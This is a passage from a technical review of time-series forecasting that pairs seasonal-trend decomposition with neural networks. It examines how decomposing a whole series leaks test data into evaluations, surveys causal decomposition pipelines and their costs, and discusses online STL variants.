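On electricity and traffic, both treatments cut the error by more than a fifth, and the difference between them is at most 3 percent. The small lead for calendar inputs is doubtful because Zeng and colleagues chose the inputs separately for each dataset and horizon, and at the longest horizon they reported the lowest errors from their search.

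The near-tie makes sense because both methods use the same information. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026), a code audit of small forecasting models, points out that CycleNet needs each window's starting position in the cycle, which a model given only past values does not have.

If the period is unknown, a forecaster can estimate it from the data. *From Tables to Time* (2025) does this for TabPFN, a network originally built for tables. The procedure removes a linear trend, measures how strongly the series repeats at each frequency, and builds seasonal inputs from the periods with the highest peaks. The model receives no lagged values, so it depends on these and other time-based inputs to describe the season.

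The most recent test uses pretrained forecasters, large models trained on many series that can forecast a new one without further training. In *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026) gave four of these models calendar information in different forms. They made a new 24-hour forecast every day for a year on nine hourly datasets from energy, transport, traffic and water supply, a much broader test than LSTM-MSNet's single horizon. One form was sines and cosines of the hour and weekday plus an on/off input for holidays. Another was a seasonal profile, the average of past values for the same hour and weekday, with holidays counted as Sundays. They recomputed this profile for every forecast. The table gives the mean MASE.

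| Forecaster | No calendar inputs | Sines, cosines and holiday input | Seasonal profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.645 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 0.844 | 0.759 | 0.697 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.752 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.654 | 0.626 | 0.628 |

The profile is a simple estimate of the season, much like the MSTL components that LSTM-MSNet takes as inputs. The profile was clearly better than the sines and cosines for three forecasters and about equal for TimesFM-3. Kreusel and colleagues did not test subtracting it instead.

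Most of the gain came on holidays. With the profile, the MASE of Chronos-2 fell from 2.23 to 1.25 on holidays, but only from 0.635 to 0.622 on other days. The sines and cosines slightly raised its MASE on other days, to 0.652. These forecasters received 8,192 past hours, nearly a year, so the input already contained the weekly pattern many times. Public holidays do not follow a daily or weekly cycle, so a seasonal component with those periods cannot predict them, whether it is subtracted or supplied as an input.

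## How can decomposition reveal test data to the model?

Leakage is the use, in training or testing, of information that would not exist at the forecast origin. Decomposition can cause it because a smoothed value usually depends on observations later than its own date. Suppose a shop sells 10, 12 and 17 units in three consecutive months, and a forecaster estimates the trend with a centred three-month average. The trend value for the middle month is (10 + 12 + 17)/3, or 13. A network that receives this 13 along with the sales of the first two months can work out the third month exactly:

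$$3 \times 13 - 12 - 10 = 17$$

The forecaster needed the third month's sales to compute the 13, which is easy to miss because all three inputs carry dates up to the second month. The formula holds for every window of the series, so the network is likely to learn something close to it. The test error then falls almost to zero, although the network has learned nothing about what drives the shop's sales. In real use the third month has not happened yet, so nobody can compute the 13, and the network loses the input it relied on.

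Longer averages reveal more of the future. If the average covers $k$ months on each side, moving it forward by one month adds one new observation and drops one old one:

$$T_t - T_{t-1} = \frac{y_{t+k} - y_{t-k-1}}{2k+1}$$

The network has both trend values and the dropped observation, so it can solve for the new observation, which lies $k$ months ahead. It can recover the values for the months in between from earlier pairs of trend values. A centred thirteen-month average therefore reveals the next six months of sales.

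Signal decomposition methods, which split a series into oscillations of different speeds, have the same problem. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) includes a short proof of this for the empirical wavelet transform. The transform's filters are symmetric, so each component gives an observation three months ahead the same weight as one three months back. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021), a paper on electricity demand, explains more generally that these components are weighted sums of neighbouring values, some of which lie in the future.

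### How test data get in

The best-known mistake is to decompose the whole series and split the components afterwards. If the toy shop's forecaster runs STL on all sixty months, the trend value for October of the fifth year is calculated partly from November's and December's sales. A network that forecasts those two months from October's trend value has the same unfair advantage as the one that received the 13. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) describes the effect for Indian monsoon rainfall. Decomposing the whole series once puts future information into both the training and the test components, and the components for the training years change when the forecaster adds another year of data.

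A simple way to check for that change is to decompose the series up to some date, add later observations, decompose again and compare the values for the dates both runs cover. Any value that changed depended on the later data. In *Two-stage variational mode decomposition and support vector regression for streamflow forecasting*, Zuo, Luo and colleagues (2020) applied variational mode decomposition (VMD), which extracts a chosen number of oscillations at once, to 791 months of flow data from the Wei River in China and then to 792. The two versions of the first component were completely different near the end of the series.

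STL's values also change when new data are added, as Hafen and colleagues saw with their daily patient counts. *Developing a Subdistrict-Level Economic Progress Index Using Geospatial Data* (2026), which applies STL to 46 quarters of data from India, warns of the same revisions at both ends of the trend. In a forecasting test, these revisions give the network information about the future that it should not have.

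A forecaster who never shows the network a trend value can still leak through the season. Suppose the season is fixed, the level is known, and each observation contains independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. An honest forecaster averages the $n$ past Decembers and expects a squared error of $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$ on the next one. A forecaster who decomposes the whole series with the "periodic" setting averages $n + 1$ Decembers, including the one in the test, and gets $\sigma^2(1 - 1/(n+1))$. Taking square roots, the leaked error is the honest error multiplied by

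$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With four past Decembers, as in the toy shop, the measured error is 20 percent lower than it should be. With ten it is 9 percent lower, and with a hundred past weeks of a weekly pattern it is only 1 percent lower. The effect is therefore largest for short monthly series. The apparent gain comes from adding the seasonal component back, not from the network.

Another mistake is to compare the forecast with a smoothed component instead of the observations. Suppose the remainder has a standard deviation of 10 units and a network forecasts the trend perfectly. Its mean absolute error is zero against the trend and about 8 units against actual sales. The smoothed target is also partly known in advance, because with STL's default trend window of 23 months, sales up to the forecast origin carry about 46 percent of the weight in next month's trend value. The component forecasts need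 to be recombined and compared with actual sales on the original scale.

Leakage can also spoil the choice of settings while the test block stays clean. The toy shop's forecaster might run STL on the first four years and choose the network's size by its error in the fourth. The test year is safe, but the validation error is too low, and by different amounts for different networks. A network that leans heavily on the trend value benefits most from the leak, so it tends to win the comparison and then disappoint in the test year. (Choosing settings on the test block itself is a form of overfitting, and it can happen without any decomposition.)

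Test data can also leak without decomposition. Cutting the series into windows before splitting it puts values from the test period in some training windows. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) measured this effect with LSTMs. The leak understated the error by up to 20.5 percent in ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten blocks and tests on each in turn, but by as little as 0.16 percent with a simple split. In a chronological split, only the windows that straddle the boundary leak, whereas decomposing the whole series can affect every test input.

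### What hydrologists found

Researchers who forecast river flow documented the problem early. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2015) combined three signal decompositions with two forecasting models, a neural network and the classical linear model ARMA. The decompositions were wavelet analysis, empirical mode decomposition (EMD) and singular spectrum analysis (SSA). They tested the six hybrids on monthly flow at two sites on the Yangtze. In the "hindcast" experiment, they decomposed the entire series first. In the "forecast" experiment, they computed the components using only data a forecaster would have had at the time.

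All six hybrids beat the plain models in the hindcast experiment but did worse than them in the forecast experiment. The ARMA hybrids show that a leak can occur without a neural network, since a linear model can also learn a formula like the one that produced the 17. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the hybrids were unsuitable for forecasting monthly flow at their sites. They left open the possibility that the hybrids could be improved, because the forecast results of the wavelet and EMD versions varied widely with how the series was extended past its last observation.

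Du, Zhao and Lei (2017) argued in *The incorrect usage of singular spectral analysis and discrete wavelet transform* that components from these two methods contain future values, so hybrid models show a falsely low prediction error and then make large errors in testing. According to Zuo and colleagues, Quilty and Adamowski (2018) set out the pitfalls of wavelet models in *Addressing the incorrect usage of wavelet-based hydrological and water resources forecasting models* and proposed a framework that discards the coefficients distorted by the ends of the series.

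Zuo and colleagues listed a 2019 study that used STL among those that decompose the entire flow record before splitting the components into training and test sets. They also warned against the obvious fix, decomposing the training and test blocks separately, because this distorts the ends of each block.

The practice continued after these papers. In 2021, *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* still judged that most studies using signal decomposition did it improperly. *VMDNet*, a September 2025 paper on electricity demand, found that existing forecasting studies with VMD often leak. These claims aren't counts, and people who propose a leak-free method have a reason to stress how common leaks are. Still, several groups have made the same complaint over ten years.

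In their forecasting guide, Hewamalage and colleagues list smoothing, decomposing or normalising the whole series before the split as indirect forms of leakage. They compare these to the familiar machine learning error of normalising data before cross-validation. Computing summary features, such as the strength of the season, from the whole series also leaks information if their values change over time. Forecasters should compute these features from the training data only, and may have to recompute them periodically or for each input window, which can take a lot of computation.

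Hewamalage and colleagues also describe a leak that affects global models. If the series in a collection cover different dates, one series can contain the future of another. For example, a network trained on a series that runs into an economic crisis has information about the crisis when it forecasts a series that ends earlier. They say this can easily happen with the M3 and M4 competition data. It would affect global networks with and without STL, so it does not obviously favour either in comparisons on those collections. The guide gives no measurements of how much any of these leaks matters.

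### The same networks with leaked and causal components

A causal decomposition uses only observations up to the forecast origin. Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, compared leaked components with components computed causally for the test period. They used six long series: wave height, wind speed, humidity, solar radiation, air pressure and temperature. They trained on the first 75 percent of each series and tested on the rest. An LSTM forecast each value from the previous twelve, and in the decomposed versions it also received the components from EMD, SSA or a wavelet transform.

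The table shows the mean squared error over the test period. Wave-height errors are in thousandths of a square metre.

| Series | Last value repeated | LSTM, raw data | EMD, leaked | EMD, causal | SSA, leaked | SSA, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave height | 3.09 | about 2.70 | 0.57 | 4.17 | 0.020 | 3.33 |
| Wind speed | 1.66 | 1.54 | 0.33 | 1.98 | 0.004 | 1.83 |
| Humidity | 8.61 | 8.31 | 0.63 | 8.79 | 0.006 | 9.37 |
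| Solar radiation | 1.51 | 1.10 | 0.42 | 1.21 | 0.007 | 1.39 |
| Air pressure | 243.7 | 188.9 | 38.2 | 302.1 | 1.48 | 201.5 |
| Temperature | 0.068 | 0.055 | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.0008 | 0.070 |

The plain LSTM's error on wave height needed a correction. The paper prints 35.76, which would be more than ten times the error from repeating the last value. The $R^2$ in the same row, 0.9836, implies an error of about 2.70, so 35.76 is almost certainly a mistake.

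Leaked SSA components cut the squared error by at least 98 percent on every series. Jiang and colleagues give 91.4 percent as their example for wave height, but that figure matches the reduction in the square root of the squared error. Leaked wavelet components cut the squared error by 84 to 99 percent, and leaked EMD components cut it by 62 to 92 percent. A wind speed forecast with an error four hundred times smaller than a well-trained LSTM's is implausible enough to be a warning sign of leakage.

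With causal test components, every decomposed version did worse than the LSTM on raw data. Squared error was 5 to 60 percent higher, though Jiang and colleagues call the difference slight. In 13 of the 18 combinations of series and decomposition, the decomposed version also did worse than repeating the last value.

The leak also affected networks other than the LSTM. On wind speed with EMD, a plain feed-forward network had an error of 1.57 on raw data, 0.37 with leaked components and 2.04 with causal ones. A Transformer, which weighs all the steps of its window against each other instead of reading them in order, had errors of 1.57, 0.37 and 2.11. Training a separate LSTM on each leaked component and adding up the forecasts made no real difference. On wave height, this design had an error of 0.48, against 0.57 for a single network with all the components.

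To find which components leaked information, Jiang and colleagues gave the LSTM one EMD component at a time. The fastest component accounted for most of the drop in error, and the slow ones contributed little. This may be because the fastest component depends on future values. EMD draws one smooth curve through the local peaks of the series and another through the troughs, then subtracts the average of the two curves. Repeating this isolates the fastest oscillation. Whether today's value is a peak depends on tomorrow's value, so today's fast component does too. For the wavelet transform, the difference between fast and slow components was small. For SSA, the first and third components leaked more than the second.

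The comparison between leaked and causal components is convincing because the gaps are very large and appear on every series. The comparison between causal components and raw data is less convincing. One passage of the paper describes a correct procedure that uses only past data for both training and test, but the equations in its methods decompose the whole training block at once. The components in each training window therefore partly contain the value the network has to forecast. The network learns to rely on this information, which is missing in the causal test.

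Two other details fit this explanation. Jiang and colleagues chose a random 10 percent of the training windows for validation, and these windows come from the same two-sided components, so the problem did not show up in the validation error. They also report that the causal test error began to rise again when training ran too long, as it would if the network relied more and more on information unavailable at test time. Their result applies to training on two-sided components and then forecasting in real time, so it does not show whether a network trained on causal components would beat one trained on raw data.

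### How STL's leak should differ

Jiang and colleagues did not test STL, which should leak test data differently. STL has no fast oscillation that flips when tomorrow's value arrives. Its trend is a wide weighted average. With a 23-month window, next month's sales carry only about 8 percent of the weight in this month's trend value, compared with a third for the three-month average. But all the months after this one together carry 46 percent, so the trend gives a blurred picture of most of the coming year.

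Suppose the deseasonalised series is a random walk, so each month's change is unpredictable and the best forecast without future data is the last value. The table shows how much of the squared error a forecaster could remove by also knowing the latest two-sided trend value, assuming the seasonal component is known exactly.

| Horizon | Centred three-month average | STL trend, 23-month window |
|---|---|---|
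| 1 month | 100% | 39% |
| 2 months | 50% | 65% |
| 4 months | 25% | 87% |
| 12 months | 8% | 46% |

One month ahead, STL's trend leaks less than the short average, but four months ahead it removes 87 percent of an error that no forecaster could reduce without future data. One-step-ahead tests, like those of Jiang and colleagues, would therefore understate how much an STL trend can leak over a longer horizon. Real series are not pure random walks, and a network would not extract the leaked information perfectly, but it would also see earlier trend values, which contain more of that information.

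How much of this leak reaches the network depends on the pipeline. If each component has its own network, the trend network receives the leaked values directly. If the forecaster removes only the seasonal component, the network receives trend plus remainder, and the leak in the trend cancels because the two add up to the observed series minus the seasonal component. The leak returns if the forecaster then subtracts the trend value of the last input month from each window, because the last number in the window becomes that month's remainder. A remainder far below zero means that sales are well below a trend estimated partly from later months, which suggests that they are about to rise.

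The seasonal component can leak more than the trend. Suppose a one-off promotion adds 30 unpredictable units to the fifth December, which is in the test set, and the forecaster has run STL on all sixty months. With Python's default seasonal window of 7, that December has a weight of 0.63 in its own seasonal value, so about 19 of the 30 units enter the seasonal component. Reseasonalising adds them to the forecast, and the measured error is about 11 units instead of 30. With the same window in R, where the weight is 0.25, the error would be about 22, and with the "periodic" setting and five Decembers about 24. The trend and the low-pass filter shift these numbers a little. The choice of software defaults can therefore roughly halve the measured error.

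STL can also mislead a network when no test data leak, much as in the causal experiment of Jiang and colleagues. Suppose the forecaster runs STL once on all the data up to the forecast origin. Most training windows end before the origin, so the trend values at their ends are computed partly from later months. The window used for the real forecast ends at the origin, where STL has no later months to use. A network that has learned to predict the future from the remainder then gets a remainder that relates to the future differently. The test error is still valid, but it is probably higher than if every training window had been decomposed causally.

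### Can a reader tell from a published paper?

Readers often cannot tell from a paper whether its decomposition included the test data. Zhang and colleagues complained in 2015 that most papers on decomposition hybrids describe their procedure too briefly to show whether they make real forecasts. Jiang and colleagues looked for clues in published figures and point to three studies whose plotted components are as long as the full record. In one, on monthly rainfall, the components have 660 values, of which the first 495 served for training and the other 165 for testing. The other two are on wave height and on a series of 1,000 points. This is good circumstantial evidence that the test data were included, especially for the wave-height study, which according to Jiang and colleagues states that it transformed the full sequences. A plot alone is weaker evidence, since someone who decomposes step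 by step in the experiment might still decompose and plot the whole series once as an illustration.

The pipeline in Arslan (2022), *A hybrid forecasting model using LSTM and Prophet for energy consumption*, combines STL with an LSTM and raises the same question. It uses 126 months of electricity consumption for each of seven countries. According to the abstract, Arslan applies STL "to the original time series" and then trains the network on the components. According to the method section, the LSTM learns from the trend and remainder, and Arslan then adds back the seasonal components "already extracted in decomposition stage".

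The paper doesn't give the date that separates training from test data or say whether the decomposition stopped there. Its table of network settings lists an input of 126 values for every country, the length of the full series, but that could describe the dataset and not the decomposition. The method is also unclear, because the text names STL but describes the `seasonal_decompose` function in Python's statsmodels library, a classical decomposition that by default uses a centred moving average for the trend. The published description is consistent with Arslan running the decomposition on all 126 months or on the training months only. In the first case, the trend would leak in the same way as the 13 did, and each seasonal value would include the test year. In the second, neither would happen.

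## How can a pipeline decompose past data only, and what does that cost?

A forecaster can easily keep the test period out of the components by decomposing only the data up to the forecast origin. Keeping later data out of the training windows is harder, because each window has its own end date and a decomposition that runs up to the origin uses data from after most of those dates. Published pipelines handle this in three ways, which differ in computing time, the amount of training data they leave and the quality of the components.

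### The procedures, step by step

The simplest is a fresh decomposition at each origin:

1. Run STL on the series up to the origin.
2. Cut the components into training windows and train the network.
3. Forecast from the latest window and add the season back.
4. Move the origin forward by one step, include the new observation and start again.

No test data can leak in this way, but nearly every training window still contains components that depend on later months.

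Window decomposition removes that dependence by treating every input window as if it were the whole history:

1. Cut the original series into pairs of input window and target months.
2. Run STL separately on each input window.
3. Extend the window's last seasonal cycle over its target months and subtract it from them.
4. Train the network on these pairs.
5. Prepare the latest window in the same way, forecast, and add the extended season back.

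Because of step 3, the training targets contain the same kind of seasonal error as a real forecast. Subtracting a season estimated from the target months would hide that error. The window must also be long enough to decompose, and R's `stl` needs more than two full cycles, so the toy shop's fifteen-month window would have to grow to at least 25 months.

Walk-forward decomposition can use more past data than the model's input window holds. Each month, the forecaster decomposes a long stretch of past data, keeps only the latest values as the input window and discards the rest. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* describes window decomposition as the special case in which nothing is discarded.

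The moving-front method in *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* keeps only the newest date's value for each component from each decomposition run. These values form new series that do not change when later data arrive, and the forecaster can cut them into windows like any other series.

### Counting the decompositions

Suppose the toy shop forecasts each month of its fifth year one month ahead, using fifteen months of input where possible. The table shows the number of STL runs and the number of training pairs available from the first four years.

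| Procedure | STL runs | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One run on all sixty months (leaks) | 1 | 33 |
| Fresh decomposition at each origin | 12 | 33 |
| Window decomposition, 25-month windows | 35 | 23 |
| Walk-forward, latest 15 months kept | 35 | 23 |
| Moving fronts | 35 | 9 |

For a short series, the lost training pairs matter far more than the extra runs. Moving fronts lose the most because the first stored value dates from month 25, so fifteen values are not available until month 39. Fresh decomposition changes the training components at every origin, so a careful forecaster would also retrain the network twelve times, which the table does not count.

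The number of runs starts to matter with long series. Bandara and colleagues needed 7 seconds to decompose 100 series of 3,601 hours with MSTL. Walk-forward decomposition of one such series, starting after two weeks, takes 3,265 runs. If run time is proportional to data length, all 100 series would take about three and a half hours, or about 70 minutes if each run covers only the latest four weeks. Both are less than the 14 hours that the best recurrent network needed on the cash-machine data.

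Signal decomposition can also take up most of the forecasting time. *VMDNet* applies VMD inside each 336-hour window, which takes 1.72 of the 1.85 milliseconds per forecast.

### Why the newest components are different

Rerunning STL before each forecast still leaves the mismatch noted earlier, because STL has later data for the ends of most training windows but not for the end of the window used for the forecast.

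The quarterly shop from the explanation of STL shows how much a trend value can change. Its true trend rises by 1 a quarter and reaches 31 in the last quarter of year 3. Here the season is known exactly, and the trend comes from a loess fit of straight lines with a window of seven quarters. In one scenario, a one-off order lifts that last quarter's deseasonalised sales from 31 to 35, and growth then continues as before. In the other, deseasonalised sales reach 31 and stay there. The table shows STL's trend estimates for that quarter as new data arrive.

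| Data available up to | One-off order: trend | One-off order: remainder | Growth stops: trend | Growth stops: remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3, Q4 | 33.51 | 1.49 | 31.00 | 0.00 |
| Year 4, Q1 | 32.22 | 2.78 | 30.61 | 0.39 |
| Year 4, Q2 | 31.91 | 3.09 | 30.43 | 0.57 |
| Year 4, Q3 | 32.15 | 2.85 | 30.54 | 0.46 |

After three quarters the values settle. A monthly trend with STL's default 23-month window takes eleven months to settle.

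When the one-off order is the latest observation, STL assigns most of it to the trend, and the remainder is 1.49, about half its final size of 2.85. A network trained on mid-series windows has learned to treat a remainder of 2.85 as a temporary jump. At the forecast origin it receives the smaller remainder and a trend that is too high, so it is likely to forecast too high.

The second scenario does more damage. In training, a remainder of 0.46 at the end of a window precedes a halt in growth, and the network can learn to use that signal. At the forecast origin, the remainder is 0.00 whether or not growth is about to stop, because the signal came from later quarters, which haven't happened yet.

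Random noise produces the same mismatch on a smaller scale. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the remainder has a standard deviation of $0.81\sigma$ in the middle of the series and only $0.57\sigma$ in the last quarter, where the trend follows the noise more closely.

Removing just the season avoids only part of the problem, because the network still trains on Decembers that are less noisy than the one it has to forecast. With the "periodic" setting and four Decembers, each December makes up a quarter of the seasonal value subtracted from it, so its deseasonalised noise in training is $\sigma\sqrt{1-1/4}$, or $0.87\sigma$. The next December is not in the average, so its noise is $\sigma\sqrt{1+1/4}$, or $1.12\sigma$.

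Window decomposition and walk-forward decomposition remove the mismatch because every training window then ends with the same kind of one-sided estimates as the window used for the actual forecast. The drawback is that the network never trains on the cleaner components. It learns how much weight to give a noisy trend value, as it must at the forecast origin. Whether these noisier components are still more useful than the raw series has to be tested.

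### Correcting the end of the series

Another approach improves the newest components themselves by extending the series with invented values before decomposing it. In the one-off order example, adding three forecast quarters of 32, 33 and 34 immediately gives the last observed quarter a trend value of 32.15, the value it will settle at. Repeating the last observation, 35, three times gives 33.12, which is hardly better than no extension. The correction therefore depends on the accuracy of a forecast, which is what the pipeline was meant to produce.

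Xiong, Bao and Hu (2013), in *Does Restraining End Effect Matter in EMD-Based Modeling Framework*, tested such corrections for EMD. EMD draws curves through the peaks and troughs of a series, and near the end there is no next peak or trough for them to pass through. The curves can swing far from the data there, and the repeated subtractions carry the error inwards. The corrections add artificial peaks and troughs beyond the end. The slope-based method, for instance, continues the spacing and slopes of the last real ones.

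Xiong and colleagues used the 111 monthly series of the NN3 forecasting competition and held out the last 18 months of each. They deseasonalised and detrended the series, split the result with EMD and forecast each component with support vector regression, which is not a neural network. Another support vector regression model combined the component forecasts. The table gives the mean sMAPE in percent.

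| Treatment | 1 month ahead | 18 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression without EMD | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| EMD, no correction | 11.2 | 20.2 |
| EMD, mirrored peaks and troughs | 11.1 | 18.3 |
| EMD, added sine wave (Coughlin's method) | 10.8 | 18.0 |
| EMD, reflected peaks and troughs (Rato's method) | 7.9 | 16.3 |
| EMD, slope-based extension | 6.5 | 16.1 |

Xiong and colleagues decomposed the training data in one run, then repeated the decomposition as each new test observation arrived, which created a mismatch between the training and test components. The slope-based extension cut the error of uncorrected EMD by 42 percent one month ahead and by 20 percent at 18 months. Even uncorrected EMD beat the same regression without EMD. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite with causal test components, although their experiment had the same mismatch.

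Their description does not say which decomposition run supplied the inputs for forecasting each month. If it was the run that already included that month, the test leaked future data, which would easily explain why the one-month error halved. If it was the run before, the result is good evidence for correcting the ends. The reported significance tests do not settle this, because they compare fifty repeated runs on the same 111 series and so measure how much the results vary between runs, not how they would vary on other data.

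### What causal pipelines have achieved

Components that leaked test data cut an LSTM's squared error by at least 62 percent. Three studies of neural networks that kept test data out of the components found much smaller gains over the same model without decomposition. A fourth such study did not measure the gain.

| Data and horizon | Decomposition | Model | Error compared with the same model without decomposition |
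|---|---|---|---|
| Polish electricity demand, 336 hours | VMD in each window | Convolutional network | 7% lower (MSE) |
| Australian electricity load, half an hour | Wavelets, walk-forward | Network with random hidden weights | 3% lower on average (RMSE) |
| Tourist arrivals in Hong Kong, 1 to 3 months | Wavelets at each origin | Bidirectional LSTM | 3 to 11% lower (relative RMSE) |
| Indian monsoon rainfall, 1 year | Wavelets, moving fronts | LSTM | Not tested |

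*VMDNet* comes closest to a complete causal design, because it decomposes the training and test windows in the same way. Unlike STL's components, the oscillations that VMD finds can change from one window to the next, so the fastest component in one window may not match the fastest in another. The network therefore also receives each component's central frequency. Each component has its own convolutional branch, and a small final network combines the branch outputs into the forecast.

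On three sets of hourly electricity data, VMDNet had the lowest error in eight of nine comparisons with six recent networks. This is weak evidence about decomposition, because the networks differ in other ways too. Some margins were also small. On the Polish data at 192 hours, the mean squared error over five runs was 0.217 for VMDNet and 0.222 for TimesNet, whose results had a standard deviation of 0.035 between runs.

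The test without VMD is more informative, though it covers only one dataset and one horizon. The error was 0.231 with VMD and 0.249 without it, a gap several times the variation between runs. But the version without VMD was also a smaller network, with a single branch instead of one per component. When the components went through a single branch, the error was 0.274, worse than with the raw data. Decomposition helped only with the larger, branched network, and nobody tested that network on raw data to see whether the extra branches would help on their own.

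The electricity-load study used twenty half-hourly series, one for each of four months of 2020 in five Australian states, and held out the last fifth of each for testing. Its network keeps its hidden-layer weights fixed at random values, so training only fits the output weights, with a single formula. The empirical wavelet transform (EWT) ran on a rolling window of past data, and the network received the last 48 values of the components together with the raw load.

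The wavelet version of the multi-layer network had a lower RMSE than the same type of network on raw data for 18 of the 20 series, and its RMSE was 3.0 percent lower on average over all 20. Wavelets also lowered the RMSE of a one-layer network on 18 series, by 4.8 percent on average. Because each comparison keeps the type of network the same, this is the cleanest evidence for causal components among these studies.

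The gain in the multi-layer pair is probably real on these data, but it is small. A simple sign test on its 18 wins out of 20 gives p = 0.0004, though this overstates the certainty because neighbouring states share weather and holidays. The paper's own significance test gives p = 0.90, but it ranks fifteen models at once and is too insensitive to detect a small, consistent gain. The study did not try the wavelets with its LSTM.

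*Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* sets out the most explicit protocol. Its proof that EWT components use future values, mentioned earlier, starts by writing each component $s_m$ as a weighted sum of observations:

$$s_m(t) = \sum_{\tau} g_m(\tau)\, s(t-\tau)$$

A positive $\tau$ refers to the past and a negative one to the future. The weights are symmetric, $g_m(-\tau) = g_m(\tau)$, because the filter multiplies each frequency by a real factor that is the same for $\omega$ and $-\omega$. A filter with no weight on the future would then have none on the past either. Only $g_m(0)$ would be left, and multiplying a series by a constant cannot separate fast movements from slow ones. With two or more components, each must therefore use future values.

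At each test origin the protocol fixes five things:

1. The scaling uses the minimum and maximum of the training data.
2. The method interpolates the monthly arrivals to a finer time grid, using only observations up to the origin.
3. The EWT runs on the data up to the origin, with frequency bands that stay as they were in the training data, so that each component keeps its meaning.
4. The network reads only the latest values of each component.
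5. The network's weights and settings come from the training data alone.

So no forecast can depend on its own target, but the five steps don't specify how to decompose the training data. If a single run covered all of it, the mismatch remains, and later values also affect the inputs in the validation block at its end.

The same bidirectional LSTM had a lower relative error with the EWT than without it in all 30 comparisons (five source markets, three horizons, with and without a weighting of social-media data). The consistency is encouraging, but the test period has only 17 months, and the errors are so low that they are hard to believe. The full method's forecasts of monthly arrivals one month ahead were off by 0.26 to 0.69 percent on average, while the published benchmarks in the paper, which used other test periods, were off by 3 to 16 percent.

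Two error figures for mainland China also conflict. An RMSE of 853 arrivals and a relative RMSE of 0.44 percent can both be correct only if some month had fewer than about 194,000 visitors, but one of the benchmarks implies roughly four million a month. Until someone reproduces the results, the protocol is more useful than the reported figures.

The rainfall study did not compare its LSTM with one trained on the raw series. It applied moving fronts to 152 yearly totals, from 1871 to 2022, which took 122 decompositions, and trained the LSTM on the stored components. Its accuracy measure is one minus the ratio of the squared RMSE to the variance of rainfall, so 1 is perfect. The LSTM scored 0.95 for 2000 to 2022 with yearly retraining and 0.90 without, while earlier hybrid models by other researchers scored 0.75 and 0.82 on different test years.

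A score of 0.95 would be remarkable for this series, because the study found almost no correlation between one year's rainfall and the next. The stored components for any year add up exactly to that year's rainfall, so if the input window included the components of the year to be forecast, the network would only have to add them up. The description of the windows does not clearly rule this out, and the study calls the forecasts without retraining "in-sample". The reported RMSE of 4.49 millimetres would also give a score of 0.997, not 0.95. Moving fronts are a sound way to store causal components, but this test is poor evidence that they improve a forecast.

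### Versions of STL that update with each observation

Repeating STL at every step is wasteful because most of the data haven't changed since the previous run. Online methods instead update the components with each new observation. The simplest is exponential smoothing, which ES-RNN builds into its network. It gives an observation $j$ steps old a weight of $\eta(1-\eta)^j$ (*Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series*, 2026), so later data never change a past estimate.

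The drawback is that the smoothed value lags behind the trend. With $\eta = 0.3$, it stays 2.3 below a trend that rises by 1 a quarter. Smoothing twice and combining the results removes the delay on a straight trend, but raises the weight of the newest observation from 0.30 to 0.51, so more noise gets through. Loess has the same trade-off at the end of a series, where it follows a straight trend without delay but gives the last point a weight of 0.63.

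*OnlineSTL* (2021) points out that any decomposition can run online if it is repeated on a window of recent data, and offers a faster alternative to doing so. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *OneShotSTL*, made the cost of an update independent of the seasonal period. Despite the name, the method replaces loess with an optimisation. For a period of $p$ observations, its starting point is to choose the trend $T$ and season $S$ that minimise

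$$\sum_t (y_t - T_t - S_t)^2 + \sum_t (S_t - S_{t-p})^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t |T_t - T_{t-1}| + \lambda_2 \sum_t |T_t - 2T_{t-1} + T_{t-2}|$$

The terms penalise a large remainder, a seasonal pattern that changes between cycles, and a trend that changes level or slope. The trend terms use absolute values, which allow an occasional abrupt jump that loess would smooth over. The online version keeps the previous cycle's seasonal estimates fixed and outputs only the newest trend and seasonal values. It gets its initial seasonal estimates by running ordinary STL on the first few cycles.

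Each update takes about 20 microseconds, so a series of 3,601 hours takes 0.07 seconds. A single MSTL run on the whole series took about as long in the test by Bandara and colleagues, though the computers differed.

He and colleagues also measured how much accuracy STL loses when it uses only a window of past data. On a simulated series with abrupt jumps in the trend, its mean absolute error for the season rose from 0.015 to 0.092, while its error for the trend stayed at 0.134. OneShotSTL's errors were 0.014 for the season and 0.007 for the trend. On another simulated series, whose seasonal pattern shifted in time, STL's error for the season was lower with the recent window (0.313) than with the whole series (0.433), because old cycles were misleading. Both series contain the kind of break that OneShotSTL was designed for, so its lead would probably be smaller on series with smooth trends.

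The forecasting test used six public datasets, including electricity use and road traffic, with four horizons each. OneShotSTL's forecast was the latest trend value plus the latest seasonal cycle, with no neural network. Its mean absolute error, averaged over the 24 settings, was 0.337. The best neural forecaster, FiLM, had an error of 0.308 but took 7,860 seconds on average to train and test, compared with 0.3 seconds for OneShotSTL. N-BEATS had an error of 0.373, and DeepAR, a recurrent network, had 0.677. OnlineSTL used the same forecasting rule as OneShotSTL and had an error of 0.707, so the quality of the online decomposition matters a great deal when nothing corrects it afterwards.

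The comparison has no seasonal naive forecast, the obvious baseline for a method that repeats the last cycle. It also doesn't show whether a network would forecast better with OneShotSTL's components than with the raw series. He and colleagues left combining OneShotSTL with other forecasting methods to future work.

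## How do two-stage pipelines overfit?

Overfitting means fitting accidents of the training data that will not recur, which can make a pipeline do badly on new data. It takes only a short series and enough adjustable parameters, and it can happen even if the decomposition is causal and no test value reached the pipeline. Two-stage pipelines are prone to it because the decomposition fits some of the noise before the network trains on what is left.

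### The season absorbs noise

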